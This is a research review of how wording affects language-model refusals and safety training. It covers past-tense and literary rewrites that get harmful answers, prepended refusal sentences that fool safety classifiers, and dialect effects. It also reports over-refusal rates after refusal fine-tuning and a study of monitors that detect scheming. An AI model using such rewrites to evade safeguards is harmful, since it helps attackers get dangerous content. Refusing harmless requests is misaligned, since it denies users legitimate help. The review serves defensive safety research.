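Adding a single word, a much smaller change than adding a style phrase, can affect refusals. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) tested eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters. They added one alarming but unrelated word to each of 130 harmful prompts that all eight models had answered. Refusals rose by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. In the model they studied most closely, refusals rose even on prompts where the model could pick out the unrelated word when asked in a separate conversation.

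Zhang and colleagues took harmless prompts that a model had refused and replaced one word in each with a less alarming synonym. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 points. Replacing a word that their method had identified as unimportant changed refusals by at most 2 points. They also ranked tens of thousands of words by their effect on one model's internal signs of refusal. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crime were at one end, and words for literary registers at the other. The placement of the literary words agrees with the large effect of Shakespearean English in the survey by Xiao and colleagues.

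The comparison with unimportant words matters because a model may refuse a prompt once and answer the identical prompt the next time. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, on 7,664 prompts from public test sets. Leaving aside the clearly harmful prompts, the researchers repeated every refused prompt four times in fresh conversations, 4,518 cases in all. Depending on the model, between 9 and 144 prompts received both refusals and answers. In a survey that collects one answer per wording, some apparent effects of wording will therefore be due to chance. Chance could explain a single striking example, such as Mistral-Nemo and its list, but it can't easily explain an increase in 32 of 36 models, because it should work in both directions about equally.

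The requests in standard test sets tend to be full of alarming words. *Intent Laundering* (2026) tested versions rewritten without them. On AdvBench, the average attack success rate was 5.38% with the original wording and 86.79% with the new one. On HarmBench, the rates were 13.79% and 79.83%. Both are among the seven sets that Xiao and colleagues used. The rewriting changed some of the context as well as the vocabulary, so some of the new requests may be less harmful than the old ones. But such large increases suggest that low attack success rates on these test sets depend heavily on words that a person with harmful aims has no reason to use.

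### Literary and scholarly rewrites

In 2025 researchers at Icaro Lab in Italy found that harmful requests in verse could get past the safety training of leading chatbots. DW's *AI language models duped by poems* (2025) reported that the reason was not entirely clear. Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) describe the lab's much larger follow-up test in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*. They took harmful requests from AILuminate, a test set from the industry consortium MLCommons, and had a language model rewrite them in several literary and scholarly styles. They then tried both sets on 31 models available in April 2026. The attack success rate was 3.84% on the original requests and 55.14% on the rewrites.

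Results differed widely between developers. Anthropic's models gave harmful answers to 16.7% of the rewrites and MiniMax's to 29.2%. OpenAI and Qwen were at about 42%, and several developers were above 65%. Individual models ranged from 9.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81.0% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Models from the same developer sometimes also differed widely. The rate was 22.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini and 59.5% for its GPT-OSS 20B, which anyone can download.

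A model's results on the original requests poorly predicted its results on the rewrites. The rate for Moonshot AI's model rose by 72.5 points to 74.1%, so it was about 2% on the original requests. The same calculation gives about 3% for Anthropic's models, so Moonshot's model would have seemed slightly safer on the original requests alone.

However, as Galisai and colleagues explain, the rewrites not only change the style but also give the model an additional task, which competes with its training to refuse. A model might fail because it doesn't recognise the harmful request in its new form, or because it recognises the request and carries out the task anyway. Training on style variants is aimed at the first kind of failure and might do little about the second. To separate them, researchers would have to test the added task in plain language, and the new style without the added task. The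 results are compatible with Galisai and colleagues' conclusion that current safety training generalizes weakly, but the 51-point gap doesn't measure the effect of style alone.

The scoring may have widened the gap somewhat. Three language models judged each response by majority vote and were told to call it unsafe whenever they were uncertain. A long literary analysis leaves more room for uncertainty than a plain refusal, so this instruction probably raised the rate of unsafe verdicts more for the rewrites than for the originals. It is unlikely to explain most of the 51-point gap, and it can't easily explain the nearly ninefold difference between models that had the same judges.

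The benchmark contains only harmful requests, so some of the differences between developers may reflect how willing their models are to answer literary or scholarly prompts at all. Testing the models on harmless requests rewritten in the same way would show how much of the difference this explains.

### Classifiers that mistake refusals for safety

A chatbot's output often passes through a safety classifier, a separate model that labels text as harmful or harmless. *When Refusal Looks Safe* audits two datasets that developers use to train such classifiers. In WildGuardMix, 10,651 of the 21,286 responses to harmful requests are refusals, and all the refusals are labeled harmless. In GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled harmful. The imbalance arises because developers tend to get the harmless responses from safety-trained models, which usually refuse, and the harmful ones from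 models without safety training, which usually don't.

A classifier trained on these data can do well by treating any refusal phrase as a sign that the response is harmless. To test whether classifiers do this, the researchers added a sentence such as "I cannot fulfill your request" to the start of harmful responses, trying three such sentences on each. For 37.7% of the harmful responses in one test set, at least one of the three changed the verdict of WildGuard, a classifier trained on WildGuardMix, from harmful to harmless. WildGuard had correctly flagged only 67.4% of the unaltered responses, so it lost more than half of its correct detections. Three control sentences, including "The capital of France is Paris", changed its verdict on 0.7%. For the two classifiers trained on GR-Train, the refusal sentences changed the verdict on 16% and 22% of responses, and the control sentences on 5%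 to 6%.

The effect grew as the refusal became more complete. "I cannot" changed 4.6% of WildGuard's verdicts, the full sentence "I cannot fulfill your request" changed 21.4%, and a version with an apology changed 37.7%. The words "fulfill your request" alone changed none. So WildGuard responded to the expression of refusal more than to particular words, but the refusal still led it to misclassify the rest of the text.

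Two other classifiers, trained on a dataset called Aegis2 or on data derived from it, changed their verdicts on only about 5% of responses, close to their rates for the control sentences. Aegis2 includes 5,200 additional safe responses of many kinds, some of which explain the harm in a request or steer the conversation towards a safer topic. Among surveys of finished models, this comes closest to showing that more varied training data reduce a dependence on wording. But the classifiers also differ in other ways, including the models they are built on. And because the added responses were all safe, they did not include harmful responses that contain a refusal, the combination missing from WildGuardMix. The variety may have helped by teaching the classifiers other signs of harmlessness. Training the same classifier with and without the 5,200 responses would test whether they helped.

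The researchers also tried repairing the classifiers without retraining them. In seven of the nine, they switched off selected internal components, at most 8.6% of the total. The average share of changed verdicts fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, while accuracy on unaltered responses stayed about the same. The classifiers still recognised genuine refusals almost as well as before, so that ability doesn't depend entirely on the components behind the mistake.

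Surveys of chatbots often use classifiers as judges, so this weakness could distort their results. Xiao and colleagues repeated their survey with two of the nine classifiers, Llama Guard 3 8B and Qwen3Guard 8B, in place of GPT-4o and found much the same pattern. But both are among the less affected classifiers. On the same test set, refusal phrases changed about 6% of their verdicts and control sentences about 4%. A more strongly affected judge would miss harmful answers that open with an apology, making attack success rates look too low.

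### Newer models

Tests of more recent models show lower attack success rates for some developers, but none isolates the effect of wording. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (June 2026) tried four families of automated attack on those two models, using 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed ways of disguising a request almost always failed, and most successes came from attacks that adapted over repeated attempts. These results may not hold for other developers' models, since Anthropic's already had the lowest rates on Galisai and colleagues' rewrites.

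Large differences between developers persisted into July, when the research organisation FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, while the estimated cost was under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

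For the models of November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. For attempts involving biological weapons, the chance was 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 3.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. In a public contest that month, where people wrote their own attacks on 24 models, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% to 11.4%. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private to stop developers from training on them, so outsiders can't tell how many of the attacks rely on style.

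Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that scores 56 models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. One of its five parts tests whether models still refuse harmful requests when common attack techniques are used. Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their developers' own services, which may include separate safety classifiers, but tests open models without any. A commercial model's good score may therefore come partly from a classifier, which would make it weaker evidence that the model itself learned to recognize harmful requests however they are worded.

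Other researchers could run the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark on the latest models, using the code linked from its *AHB* page in Inspect Evals, a public catalogue of AI tests. But the benchmark has been public since April, so developers may have trained newer models on its styles. If they have, a low attack success rate would show only that a newer model had passed a new-request test.

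## Training experiments with genre and tense variants

To test whether more varied safety data makes refusals depend less on wording, researchers have to train a model on it and compare the result with the same model before training, or with a copy trained on plainer data. A 2024 experiment did this with tense, which often changes only a few words of a request.

### The past-tense gap

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, found that chatbots often answered harmful requests that were reworded as questions about the past. For example, "How do I write a fake five-star review?" would become "How did people write fake five-star reviews?" They took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite each one up to 20 times. GPT-4o gave a harmful answer to at least one rewrite for 88%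 of the requests, compared with 1% when given the original wording. The rate for rewrites was 74% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 53% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 27% for Llama 3 8B, none of which had given a harmful answer to an original request.

The 20 attempts explain only part of this difference, since a single past-tense rewriting was enough for 57% of the requests to GPT-4o. If every request had a 57% chance of success on each attempt, at least one of the 20 attempts would almost always have succeeded. The success rate after 20 attempts was 88%, so GPT-4o must have refused some requests much more reliably than others. The attack worked less well on requests involving harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that these requests contain telltale words that remain after the change of tense, which fits the finding by Zhang and colleagues that single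 alarming words can cause refusals.

Putting the requests in the future tense was less effective. The attack success rate was 61% for GPT-4o, 25% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the safety data may contain more requests about future or hypothetical events, or that the models may treat questions about history as more innocent.

The second reason would not be entirely a mistake on the models' part, because a question about the past can mean something different from the original request. In one example that Andriushchenko and Flammarion gave the rewriting model, an instruction to write a social media post becomes a question about how people had influenced others, which a historian might ask. The judges compared each answer with the original request, so a purely historical answer should not have counted as harmful, but judges differ in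 how strictly they apply this. GPT-4o's rate was 88% with GPT-4 as the judge and 65% with Llama 3 70B. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also found that many of the answers counted as harmful from OpenAI's o1 models were generic and would have been less useful to an attacker. The tense gap is therefore real but probably smaller than the headline figures suggest.

These models are now old, but *PAST2HARM* (2026) still reports a gap in models that process images as well as text, and attributes it to safety data whose requests are mostly in the present tense.

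### Training on past-tense requests

Andriushchenko and Flammarion then tested whether fine-tuning on safety data could teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests written in the past tense. They set aside half of the 100 requests for testing and rewrote the other half in the past tense, producing 394 versions. They paired each version with the response "Sorry, I can't help with that", mixed these examples with ordinary conversations in four proportions, and fine-tuned the model on each mix.

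The table gives the results, with GPT-4 as the judge and up to 20 attempts per request. The over-refusal rate was measured on 100 harmless requests about the same topics as the harmful ones. The numbers of conversations are calculated from the proportions.

| Share of refusals in the training data | Ordinary conversations (approximate) | Attack success rate, past tense | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
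| Before fine-tuning | – | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 19,300 | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 7,500 | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 3,500 | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 900 | 0% | 61% |

All four mixes contain the same 394 refusals, so the differences between them come from the ordinary conversations. With about 900 ordinary conversations, the model refused most of the harmless requests. With 19,300 (the 2% mix), over-refusal rose by only 3 points, while attack success fell by 50 points. The 2% mix did better on both measures than Llama 3 8B, which had an attack success rate of 27% and an over-refusal rate of 19%.

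With 50 test requests, a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The 74% appears to come from all 100 requests, because another judge's figure for the original model is 47%, which is impossible with 50 requests. Neither point is a reason to doubt that the rate fell from 74% to nearly zero.

The training and test requests were different, but they had the same tense and came from the same rewriting model with the same instructions. The experiment was therefore a new-request test, which the fine-tuned models passed easily. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested those models on present-tense and past-tense requests. A new-style test could have used future-tense requests, which had a 25% attack success rate against the original GPT-3.5 Turbo. The experiment shows that a developer can close a known gap with a few hundred examples, but it gives no reason to expect that doing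 so closes any other gap.

It also leaves open what the model learned to refuse. Every refusal in the training data followed a past-tense question, and the ordinary conversations weren't chosen to include harmless past-tense questions on alarming subjects. The model may therefore have learned to refuse any question about how people did something sinister. The over-refusal test can't rule this out, because its harmless requests come from the benchmark and aren't rewritten in the past tense. Ordinary history questions, such as how smugglers hid alcohol during Prohibition, would test this better.

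Using the same refusal sentence 394 times may have added to the over-refusal. Kim and Kim replaced a stock refusal with 15 different wordings and kept the reasons that followed it. Their model then answered more of the harmless requests that sound alarming, though still fewer than the model trained on reasons alone.

Other researchers have also found large effects of style. *Say It Differently* (2025) tested eleven styles and reports that fearful, curious and compassionate wordings were especially effective as jailbreaks. The paper recommends defences that take account of style, but leaves refusal training on those styles for later work.

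### How harmless training weakens refusals in one style

The survey by Xiao and colleagues suggested that a model comes to associate familiar styles with harmless intent. To test this, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmless data whose style they controlled. They took 1,000 ordinary instructions and cut each to its core, such as "Explain the role of analytics in marketing." They then made four versions of the data by adding a request for a list or a poem at the beginning or end of each instruction. A fifth version kept the instructions' original mixture of styles, and a sixth had no style phrases. GPT-4o wrote the answers, and Xiao and colleagues removed any that dealt with safety. They tested the fine-tuned models on the 2,134 harmful requests from their survey, rewritten in the same six forms.

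Training on harmless data raised the attack success rate whatever the data's style, as earlier researchers had found. The rate rose much more sharply when the harmful requests had the same style as the training data. For example, a model trained on harmless poems became especially likely to write harmful ones. Training on lists did the most damage overall, including some on requests in other styles, and training on the original mixture did the least. Mixing in more instructions without style phrases largely prevented the sharp rise. Xiao and colleagues repeated the experiment with news stories and legal documents and found the same pattern.

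They also checked whether the model was reacting to particular words. After training the model on requests that began "Create a list to...", they tested harmful requests that asked for a list in other words, and the attack success rate still rose considerably. The rate rose much less when the training and test requests shared opening words but did not both ask for a list. The model had linked compliance to the idea of a list more than to the phrase. This is mildly encouraging for style variants, since a model that links compliance to a style in general could perhaps link caution to it in the same way.

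The experiment is stronger evidence than the survey because the models began as identical copies and learned from the same underlying instructions. But it doesn't rule out the other explanation, that training on poems just makes a model better at following requests for poems.

### SafeStyle

Xiao and colleagues' remedy, SafeStyle, adds a few safety examples in the style of the harmless data. If a company fine-tunes a model on 10,000 requests for poems, SafeStyle adds 50 harmful requests for poems (about 0.5% of the data), each with a refusal. The harmful requests come from an existing safety dataset, so the developer only has to add the style.

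Xiao and colleagues tested whether the style of these safety examples mattered by comparing several styles, using 50 examples each time. For a model trained on lists, safety examples in mixed styles or with no style phrase also reduced the attack success rate. For a model trained on poems, only safety examples that asked for poems fully preserved its refusals.

The next experiment compared SafeStyle with other defences in six styles. Unmatched safety data keep their original mix of styles, while Paraphrase rewords the safety examples to resemble the harmless data. The table gives the percentage-point change in Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate on harmful requests in the same style as the harmless training data.

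| Style of the harmless data | No safety data | Unmatched safety data | Paraphrase | Matched safety data (SafeStyle) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | +28.0 | −3.2 | −2.2 | −3.6 |
| Poem | +39.4 | +16.6 | +22.4 | −1.5 |
| News story | +34.2 | +4.5 | +7.3 | −8.2 |
| Legal document | +56.7 | +9.6 | +8.6 | −8.6 |
| Shakespearean English | +13.2 | −6.9 | −4.9 | −34.0 |
| Code | +36.0 | −1.7 | −2.4 | −8.4 |

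Matched safety data gave the best result in every row, but its advantage over unmatched data varied greatly. The advantage was 0.4 points for lists, 18.1 for poems and 27.1 for Shakespearean English. Unmatched examples achieved more than half of the total improvement in every style except Shakespearean English. On legal documents, for example, they reduced the rise from 56.7 points to 9.6, and matching the style lowered the result by another 18.2. Much of SafeStyle's benefit for this model therefore comes from including any safety examples, whatever their style.

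Matching mattered more for Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller model. After training on legal documents, its attack success rate rose by 70.5 points without safety data and by 44.5 with unmatched data, but fell by 6.4 with matched data. The results for Llama held with two other judges. With Llama Guard as the judge, the attack success rate for poems rose by 20.8 points with unmatched data and fell by 2.7 with matched data.

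Paraphrase did poorly on poems, which suggests that a general resemblance to the harmless data is not enough. Its rewordings may not have reliably asked for poems.

A method that uses no safety examples also did well. It limits how far fine-tuning can change the first few words of a model's answers, where a refusal normally begins. On poems, Llama's attack success rate rose by only 0.6 points. But the model learned less from the harmless data than with SafeStyle. Xiao and colleagues measured this by how often a judge preferred the model's answer to GPT-4o's, after adjusting for length. On poems, this win rate rose by 12.2 points with the method and by 16.6 with SafeStyle.

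Because requests for one fixed style are artificial, Xiao and colleagues also fine-tuned models on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of varied instructions. They used GPT-4o in SafeStyle to find common style phrases in each collection and work them into the 50 safety examples. Across three models and both collections, style-matched safety data beat unmatched data by 0.6 to 5.8 points. The improvement was usually much smaller than for poems, probably because safety examples in mixed styles already resemble harmless data in mixed styles.

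These are new-request tests, and fairly easy ones in terms of style. The safety examples and the test requests began with the same short phrase, such as "Write a poem to", so the model had to recognise harm after a familiar opening. As in the survey, the requests themselves were in plain English.

Xiao and colleagues did not measure over-refusal. They used XSTest, which is designed to detect it, but took only the harmful prompts. A model that refused poems in general would have had lower win rates, since a refusal would normally lose to a real answer, but win rates rose by about as much as they did without safety data. Refusing harmless poems about murder or drugs would probably not lower win rates noticeably, because few ordinary instructions are of that kind. Some of the fall in attack success may therefore have come with over-refusal that these experiments could not detect. Andriushchenko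 and Flammarion's results make this a serious possibility, although refusals made up at least 2% of their data and only about 0.5% of SafeStyle's.

### SafeStyle in other styles

Xiao and colleagues also report that SafeStyle protects models in styles absent from training. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on news stories or legal documents and measured the change in its attack success rate, both on the original 2,134 harmful requests and on average over all six styles. The table gives both changes in percentage points.

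| Defence | Trained on news: original requests | Trained on news: six-style average | Trained on legal: original requests | Trained on legal: six-style average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety data | +0.8 | +1.6 | +52.3 | +56.3 |
| Unmatched safety data | −0.3 | −1.0 | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| Paraphrase | −0.4 | −0.7 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| Limited change to first words | −0.1 | −1.0 | −0.6 | −1.3 |
| SafeStyle | −0.6 | −1.6 | −0.9 | −1.5 |

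SafeStyle has the best figure in each column, but by small margins. It beats unmatched data by 0.6 points in both averages. On the original requests, the margins are 0.3 and 0.4 points, or about six and nine requests out of 2,134.

The averages also include the trained style, where SafeStyle has its largest advantage. It is possible to estimate the other five styles by combining these figures with the earlier ones. If A is the average change over six styles and T is the change in the trained style, the average over the other five is

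(6A − T) / 5

After training on news, the estimate for SafeStyle is (6 × −1.6 + 8.2) / 5, a fall of about 0.3 points. For unmatched data it is (6 × −1.0 − 4.5) / 5, a fall of 2.1 points. After training on legal documents, the estimated falls are 0.1 points for SafeStyle and 3.0 for unmatched data. By these estimates, matching the safety data to one style gave slightly less protection in the others.

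The estimates assume that the two sets of results are comparable, but they may not be. Without safety data, training on news raised attack success on news requests by 34.2 points. For the average rise to be only 1.6 points, attack success in the other five styles would have to fall by about 4.9 points on average, yet in Xiao and colleagues' earlier experiments, training on harmless data raised it in every style. The calculation is therefore too uncertain to show that SafeStyle is worse in new styles. The published averages show that a model fine-tuned with SafeStyle refused about as often as it did before fine-tuning, but so did models with unmatched safety data, so the averages don't show that matching helps in new styles either.

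Even a clear success would be limited evidence of value generalization, because SafeStyle starts from a model that already refuses many harmful requests and tries to prevent later training from undoing this. A model that still refuses in Shakespearean English after training on news may only have kept an ability it already had.

### Choosing which safety examples to use

If matched examples mainly help in their own style, one option for a developer who can't predict the style of future requests is to make the safety data as varied as possible. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2026, first posted in 2025) tested how the similarity between a model's safety data and the harmless or harmful data used in later fine-tuning affects robustness. Xiao and colleagues cite it as evidence that diverse safety data makes models more robust, but the experiment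 varied that similarity, not the diversity of the safety data.

Hsiung and colleagues started with Llama-2-7B before any safety training. They trained it to follow instructions and to refuse, using either all 7,774 of their safety examples or a subset of 5,000 or 1,000. For each subset, they chose examples at random or took those whose activations in the model were most or least similar to its activations on the data for later fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned the model on that data.

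After training on 5,000 safety examples and then on Alpaca, the model gave harmful answers to 44.7% of harmful requests when the safety examples were the most similar to Alpaca, 41.3% when they were chosen at random and 39.7% when they were the least similar. The order was the same after training on summaries of conversations, but not after training on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs. In that case, the least similar set of 5,000 had the highest rate, 69.7%, compared with 67.0% for the most similar set.

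The number of safety examples usually made a larger difference. Using all 7,774 gave a rate of 32.3% after fine-tuning on Alpaca, better than any selection of 5,000. Before that fine-tuning, the rate was 21.7% with 1,000 random examples, 6.7% with 5,000 and 3.3% with all of them. The full set was probably also more varied than the selections, so these figures can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

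These results don't necessarily contradict SafeStyle, which makes safety data more similar to the harmless data, because the two methods use safety data at different times. In Hsiung and colleagues' main comparison, safety training ended before the later fine-tuning began. They suggest that similar data affects the same parts of the network, so the later training overwrites more of what the model learned about safety. SafeStyle mixes the safety examples into the later training, where they can counteract its effects. The evidence for overwriting is modest. After 20 steps of training on the harmful pairs, the model's rate of harmful answers was 82.0% with the most similar safety data and 79.0% with the least similar.

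Hsiung and colleagues' findings on uniform data fit the style experiments better. They sorted Alpaca's instructions into 20 groups by the model's activations and fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama 2 on 100 examples from a group made up mostly of requests for lists. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to 56.3%, compared with 40.7% after fine-tuning on 100 examples that an earlier method had picked for their similarity to harmful data. A narrow set of innocent requests can therefore do more damage than a set that resembles harmful data, which helps explain why Xiao and colleagues saw the smallest rise after training on mixed styles.

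A developer can also use a model's activations to look for variety. Two wordings that seem very different to a person may affect the model in nearly the same way, in which case the second adds little. Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, using 1,494 prompts from 32 papers, all designed to get past safety training. They recorded the activations of Mistral-7B, an open model with weak safety training, at the end of each prompt and reduced them to 25 numbers per prompt. Prompts from supposedly different types of attack often had similar activations.

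They then chose training prompts one at a time. If z_i is the list of 25 numbers for prompt i, the next choice is the prompt with the largest value of

min ‖z_i − z_j‖, taken over all prompts j already chosen

This is the prompt farthest from its nearest already chosen neighbour. Kang and colleagues compared the method with random selection, using training sets that combined 50 to 100 such prompts with the same harmless instructions. They tested the resulting models on two sets of 2,000 adversarial requests.

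Selecting prompts by activations produced more refusals than random selection in all 12 comparisons, but only by 5 to 37 out of 2,000. With 100 training prompts, the model refused 498 requests from one test set, compared with 461 after random selection. Chance could explain many of these differences individually. Their consistent direction is stronger evidence, although the comparisons used the same test requests and are not independent. Increasing the number of randomly chosen prompts from 50 to 100 had a much larger effect, raising refusals from 125 to 461 on one test set and from 169 to 905 on the other. Since the score counts refusals of adversarial requests, it would also rise if a model became more inclined to refuse in general.

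Choosing examples this way may be worthwhile for a developer with resources for only 100 safety examples. Most developers will probably gain more from adding examples, since producing style variants with a language model takes little effort. The method may be more useful for checking whether the model distinguishes between all ten styles in a planned set of ten.

### Quantity, matching and indifference to style

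The larger number of safety examples is an obvious explanation for any improvement after training on style variants, given the results of Hsiung and colleagues and of Kang and colleagues. Ten versions of each request mean ten times as many examples, so a fair comparison has to hold the number constant. Xiao and colleagues did this when they changed only the style of 50 examples, which means the large differences for poems can't be due to quantity. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had no comparable control. They could have fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 present-tense refusals to see how much of the fall in past-tense attack success came from extra refusal training alone.

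*TRIDENT* (2025) provides a better test of variety by comparing three safety datasets made from the same harmful instructions. One puts them in the past tense, one uses a single other type of rewriting, and one uses many types. Llama-3.1-8B was safest after training on the varied set. Training also reduced the success of some types of rewriting that were not in the data, which the paper attributes to similarities between types. This is some evidence that the benefit extends to new styles, but the rewritings are tactics for getting round safety training, and many of them change more than style. If similarity is the reason, the benefit should shrink as new wordings become less like those in the training data.

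*CHASE* (2026) supports this view. A model trained on rewritings from one automated attack became much more resistant to that attack, but its resistance to attacks that work differently improved less. *Multitask Mayhem* (2024) reports a similar limitation for types of task. Existing safety datasets did not reliably protect models across tasks such as translation and classification, but a new dataset covering several tasks lowered attack success across a range of them.

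More varied training data doesn't always help models with unfamiliar cases. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) trained guard models, which flag bad behaviour by other models, on increasingly diverse data. The guard models became consistently better at detecting scheming, but showed little improvement or got worse on other kinds of failure. Detecting new kinds of misconduct is harder than recognising a familiar harmful request in a new style, so the result doesn't directly contradict *TRIDENT*, but it is evidence against assuming that diversity alone produces general understanding.

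If safety training had made refusals independent of style, matching would not matter, because a model could learn from unmatched examples to refuse harmful requests and apply this to poems. Llama did so only in part. With unmatched examples, attack success on poems still rose by 16.6 points. Matched examples prevented the rise, but one would expect this whether the model had learned to ignore style or only to be careful with poems.

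Research on what models represent internally favours the narrower explanation. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) studied 138 models after fine-tuning on harmless data. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. The researchers trained simple classifiers to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the original models' activations, then applied the same classifiers to the fine-tuned models. The activations still contained the information about harmfulness, but fine-tuning had weakened its connection to refusal.

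If the same is true of Xiao and colleagues' models, a Llama trained on harmless poems could still distinguish a harmful request for a poem from a harmless one, but had mostly stopped acting on the difference. This would explain how 50 examples could be enough, because getting a model to act on the difference again in one style should take much less data than teaching it to recognise harm in that style. It would also explain why the benefit appears mostly in the matched style. Applying the same kind of classifier to models trained with matched and unmatched examples would test this explanation.

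## Dialects and less-used languages

Unlike verse, dialect is how millions of people write ordinary messages every day. A developer who trains on dialect variants therefore wants the model to refuse harmful requests in dialect as reliably as in standard English, and to treat harmless users of the dialect as well as anyone else. Few experiments have trained a model on dialect. Most of the training evidence comes from translation, often into languages that are scarce in models' training text.

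### Does dialect alone weaken refusals?

*What Drives Dialectal Jailbreaks?* (Xu, 2026) tested harmful requests in Chinese varieties. Plain dialect translations succeeded 0% to 8% of the time, while automated prompt search succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every variety, including standard Mandarin. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which used human annotators, found that when users tried to get around models' safety training in Cantonese and several other languages, the models gave warnings but sometimes still included part of the harmful instructions.

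The results for Nigerian Pidgin, a creole that shares much of its vocabulary with English, are less reassuring. For *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) wrote or adapted 400 harmful requests for Nigerian settings. A native speaker translated them into Pidgin, and other native speakers judged the answers of six models. The attack success rate was higher in Pidgin than in English for four of the six, rising from 16% to 31% for Llama 3.3 70B, from 13% to 28% for Qwen3 32B, from 34% to 46% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 18% to 23% for GPT-4o Mini. It barely changed for Gemini 2.0 Flash and fell from 60% to 48% for Aya 101, a model built to cover 101 languages. Each figure is based on about 120 answers, so chance could explain the 5-point rise but probably not the two 15-point rises.

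Llama 3.3 70B refused 38% of the requests in English and 36% in Pidgin, so fewer refusals explain little of its change. The answers it did give were harmful more often. On requests for harmful instructions, Pidgin made as little difference on average as dialect did in the Chinese tests, and the six models had an average refusal rate of 52% and an average attack success rate of 27% in both English and Pidgin. The increase in attack success rate came from the other categories, hate speech, political misinformation and cultural stereotypes. Stereotypes had the highest rate in Pidgin, at 44%. In Pidgin, the models may be worse at noticing an insulting generalisation than at recognising a request for something dangerous.

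### How dialect affects harmless users

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, gave two small open models 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia about race, gender, religion and politics, and asked for a one-sentence response to each. In some prompts the user said he was Black, White or Singaporean. In others he stated no identity, and the instruction was in standard English, African American English or Singlish, an English creole spoken in Singapore.

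One model, Qwen-3-VL-8B, never refused. The other, Gemma-3-12B, often failed to complete the sentence, usually returning a request for the full prompt instead. It did this 630 times (28%) when the user said he was Black, 116 times (5%) when the instruction was in African American English and 16 times when it was in Singlish. Haq and Saldías conclude that dialect gets past safety filters, which they call a "dialect jailbreak".

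Haq and Saldías's own figures for plain standard English with no stated identity make this doubtful. The model failed in the same way 95 times there, slightly less often than with African American English. The large difference is between prompts that state an identity and prompts that don't. Only 38 of the 1,743 responses they count as refusals were outright refusals, and asking for the rest of an unfinished sentence is not obviously a safety measure. Only the instruction was in dialect, with one version per dialect, so the low figure for Singlish may depend on the wording of one sentence.

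The differences in quality were small. Haq and Saldías measured how similar each response was to the original Wikipedia text, and the estimated differences between groups were all below 0.01 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. A classifier's score for negative portrayal, which also runs from 0 to 1, was 0.016 higher with Singlish than with standard English and 0.006 higher with African American English.

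Larger effects appear in reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. If a reward model is biased against a dialect, a developer who trains on dialect variants may pass the bias on to the model being trained. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, before and after a rule-based program rewrote the prompts and answers in African American English. After the rewrite, all 17 models were worse at picking the better answer, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One prompt asked for the PIN of a partner's iPhone. In standard English, the reward model scored a refusal higher, but in African American English it scored the answer that gave the PIN higher.

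All 17 models also gave the rewritten answers lower scores than the originals, and the reward models tended to favour standard English replies even when the prompt was in African American English. But when Mire and colleagues compared 2,365 texts that people had written or spoken in African American English with human translations into standard English, 11 of the 17 models gave the African American English versions the higher average score. Part of the apparent bias may therefore be a reaction to awkward rewriting. In an earlier check of one of the program's two components, students who spoke the dialect rated its output about 3 out of 5 for naturalness. Developers who produce dialect variants automatically could have the same problem, because a judge may mark down text that no speaker would have typed.

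### Training on dialect data

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest direct test of dialect augmentation. It used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a human translation into standard English. Three models rated every tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, including intelligence, politeness and laziness. The models generally gave the standard versions higher scores for good traits and lower scores for bad ones. The gap usually widened when a model rated both versions side by side.

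Kondapally and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to give both versions of a tweet the same rating. The target for each pair was the score that the model had originally given the standard version on its own. They trained on 80% of the pairs, used 10% to choose settings and tested on the remaining 10%. For each trait they measured the bias as

d = (average difference between the two ratings) / (standard deviation of the differences)

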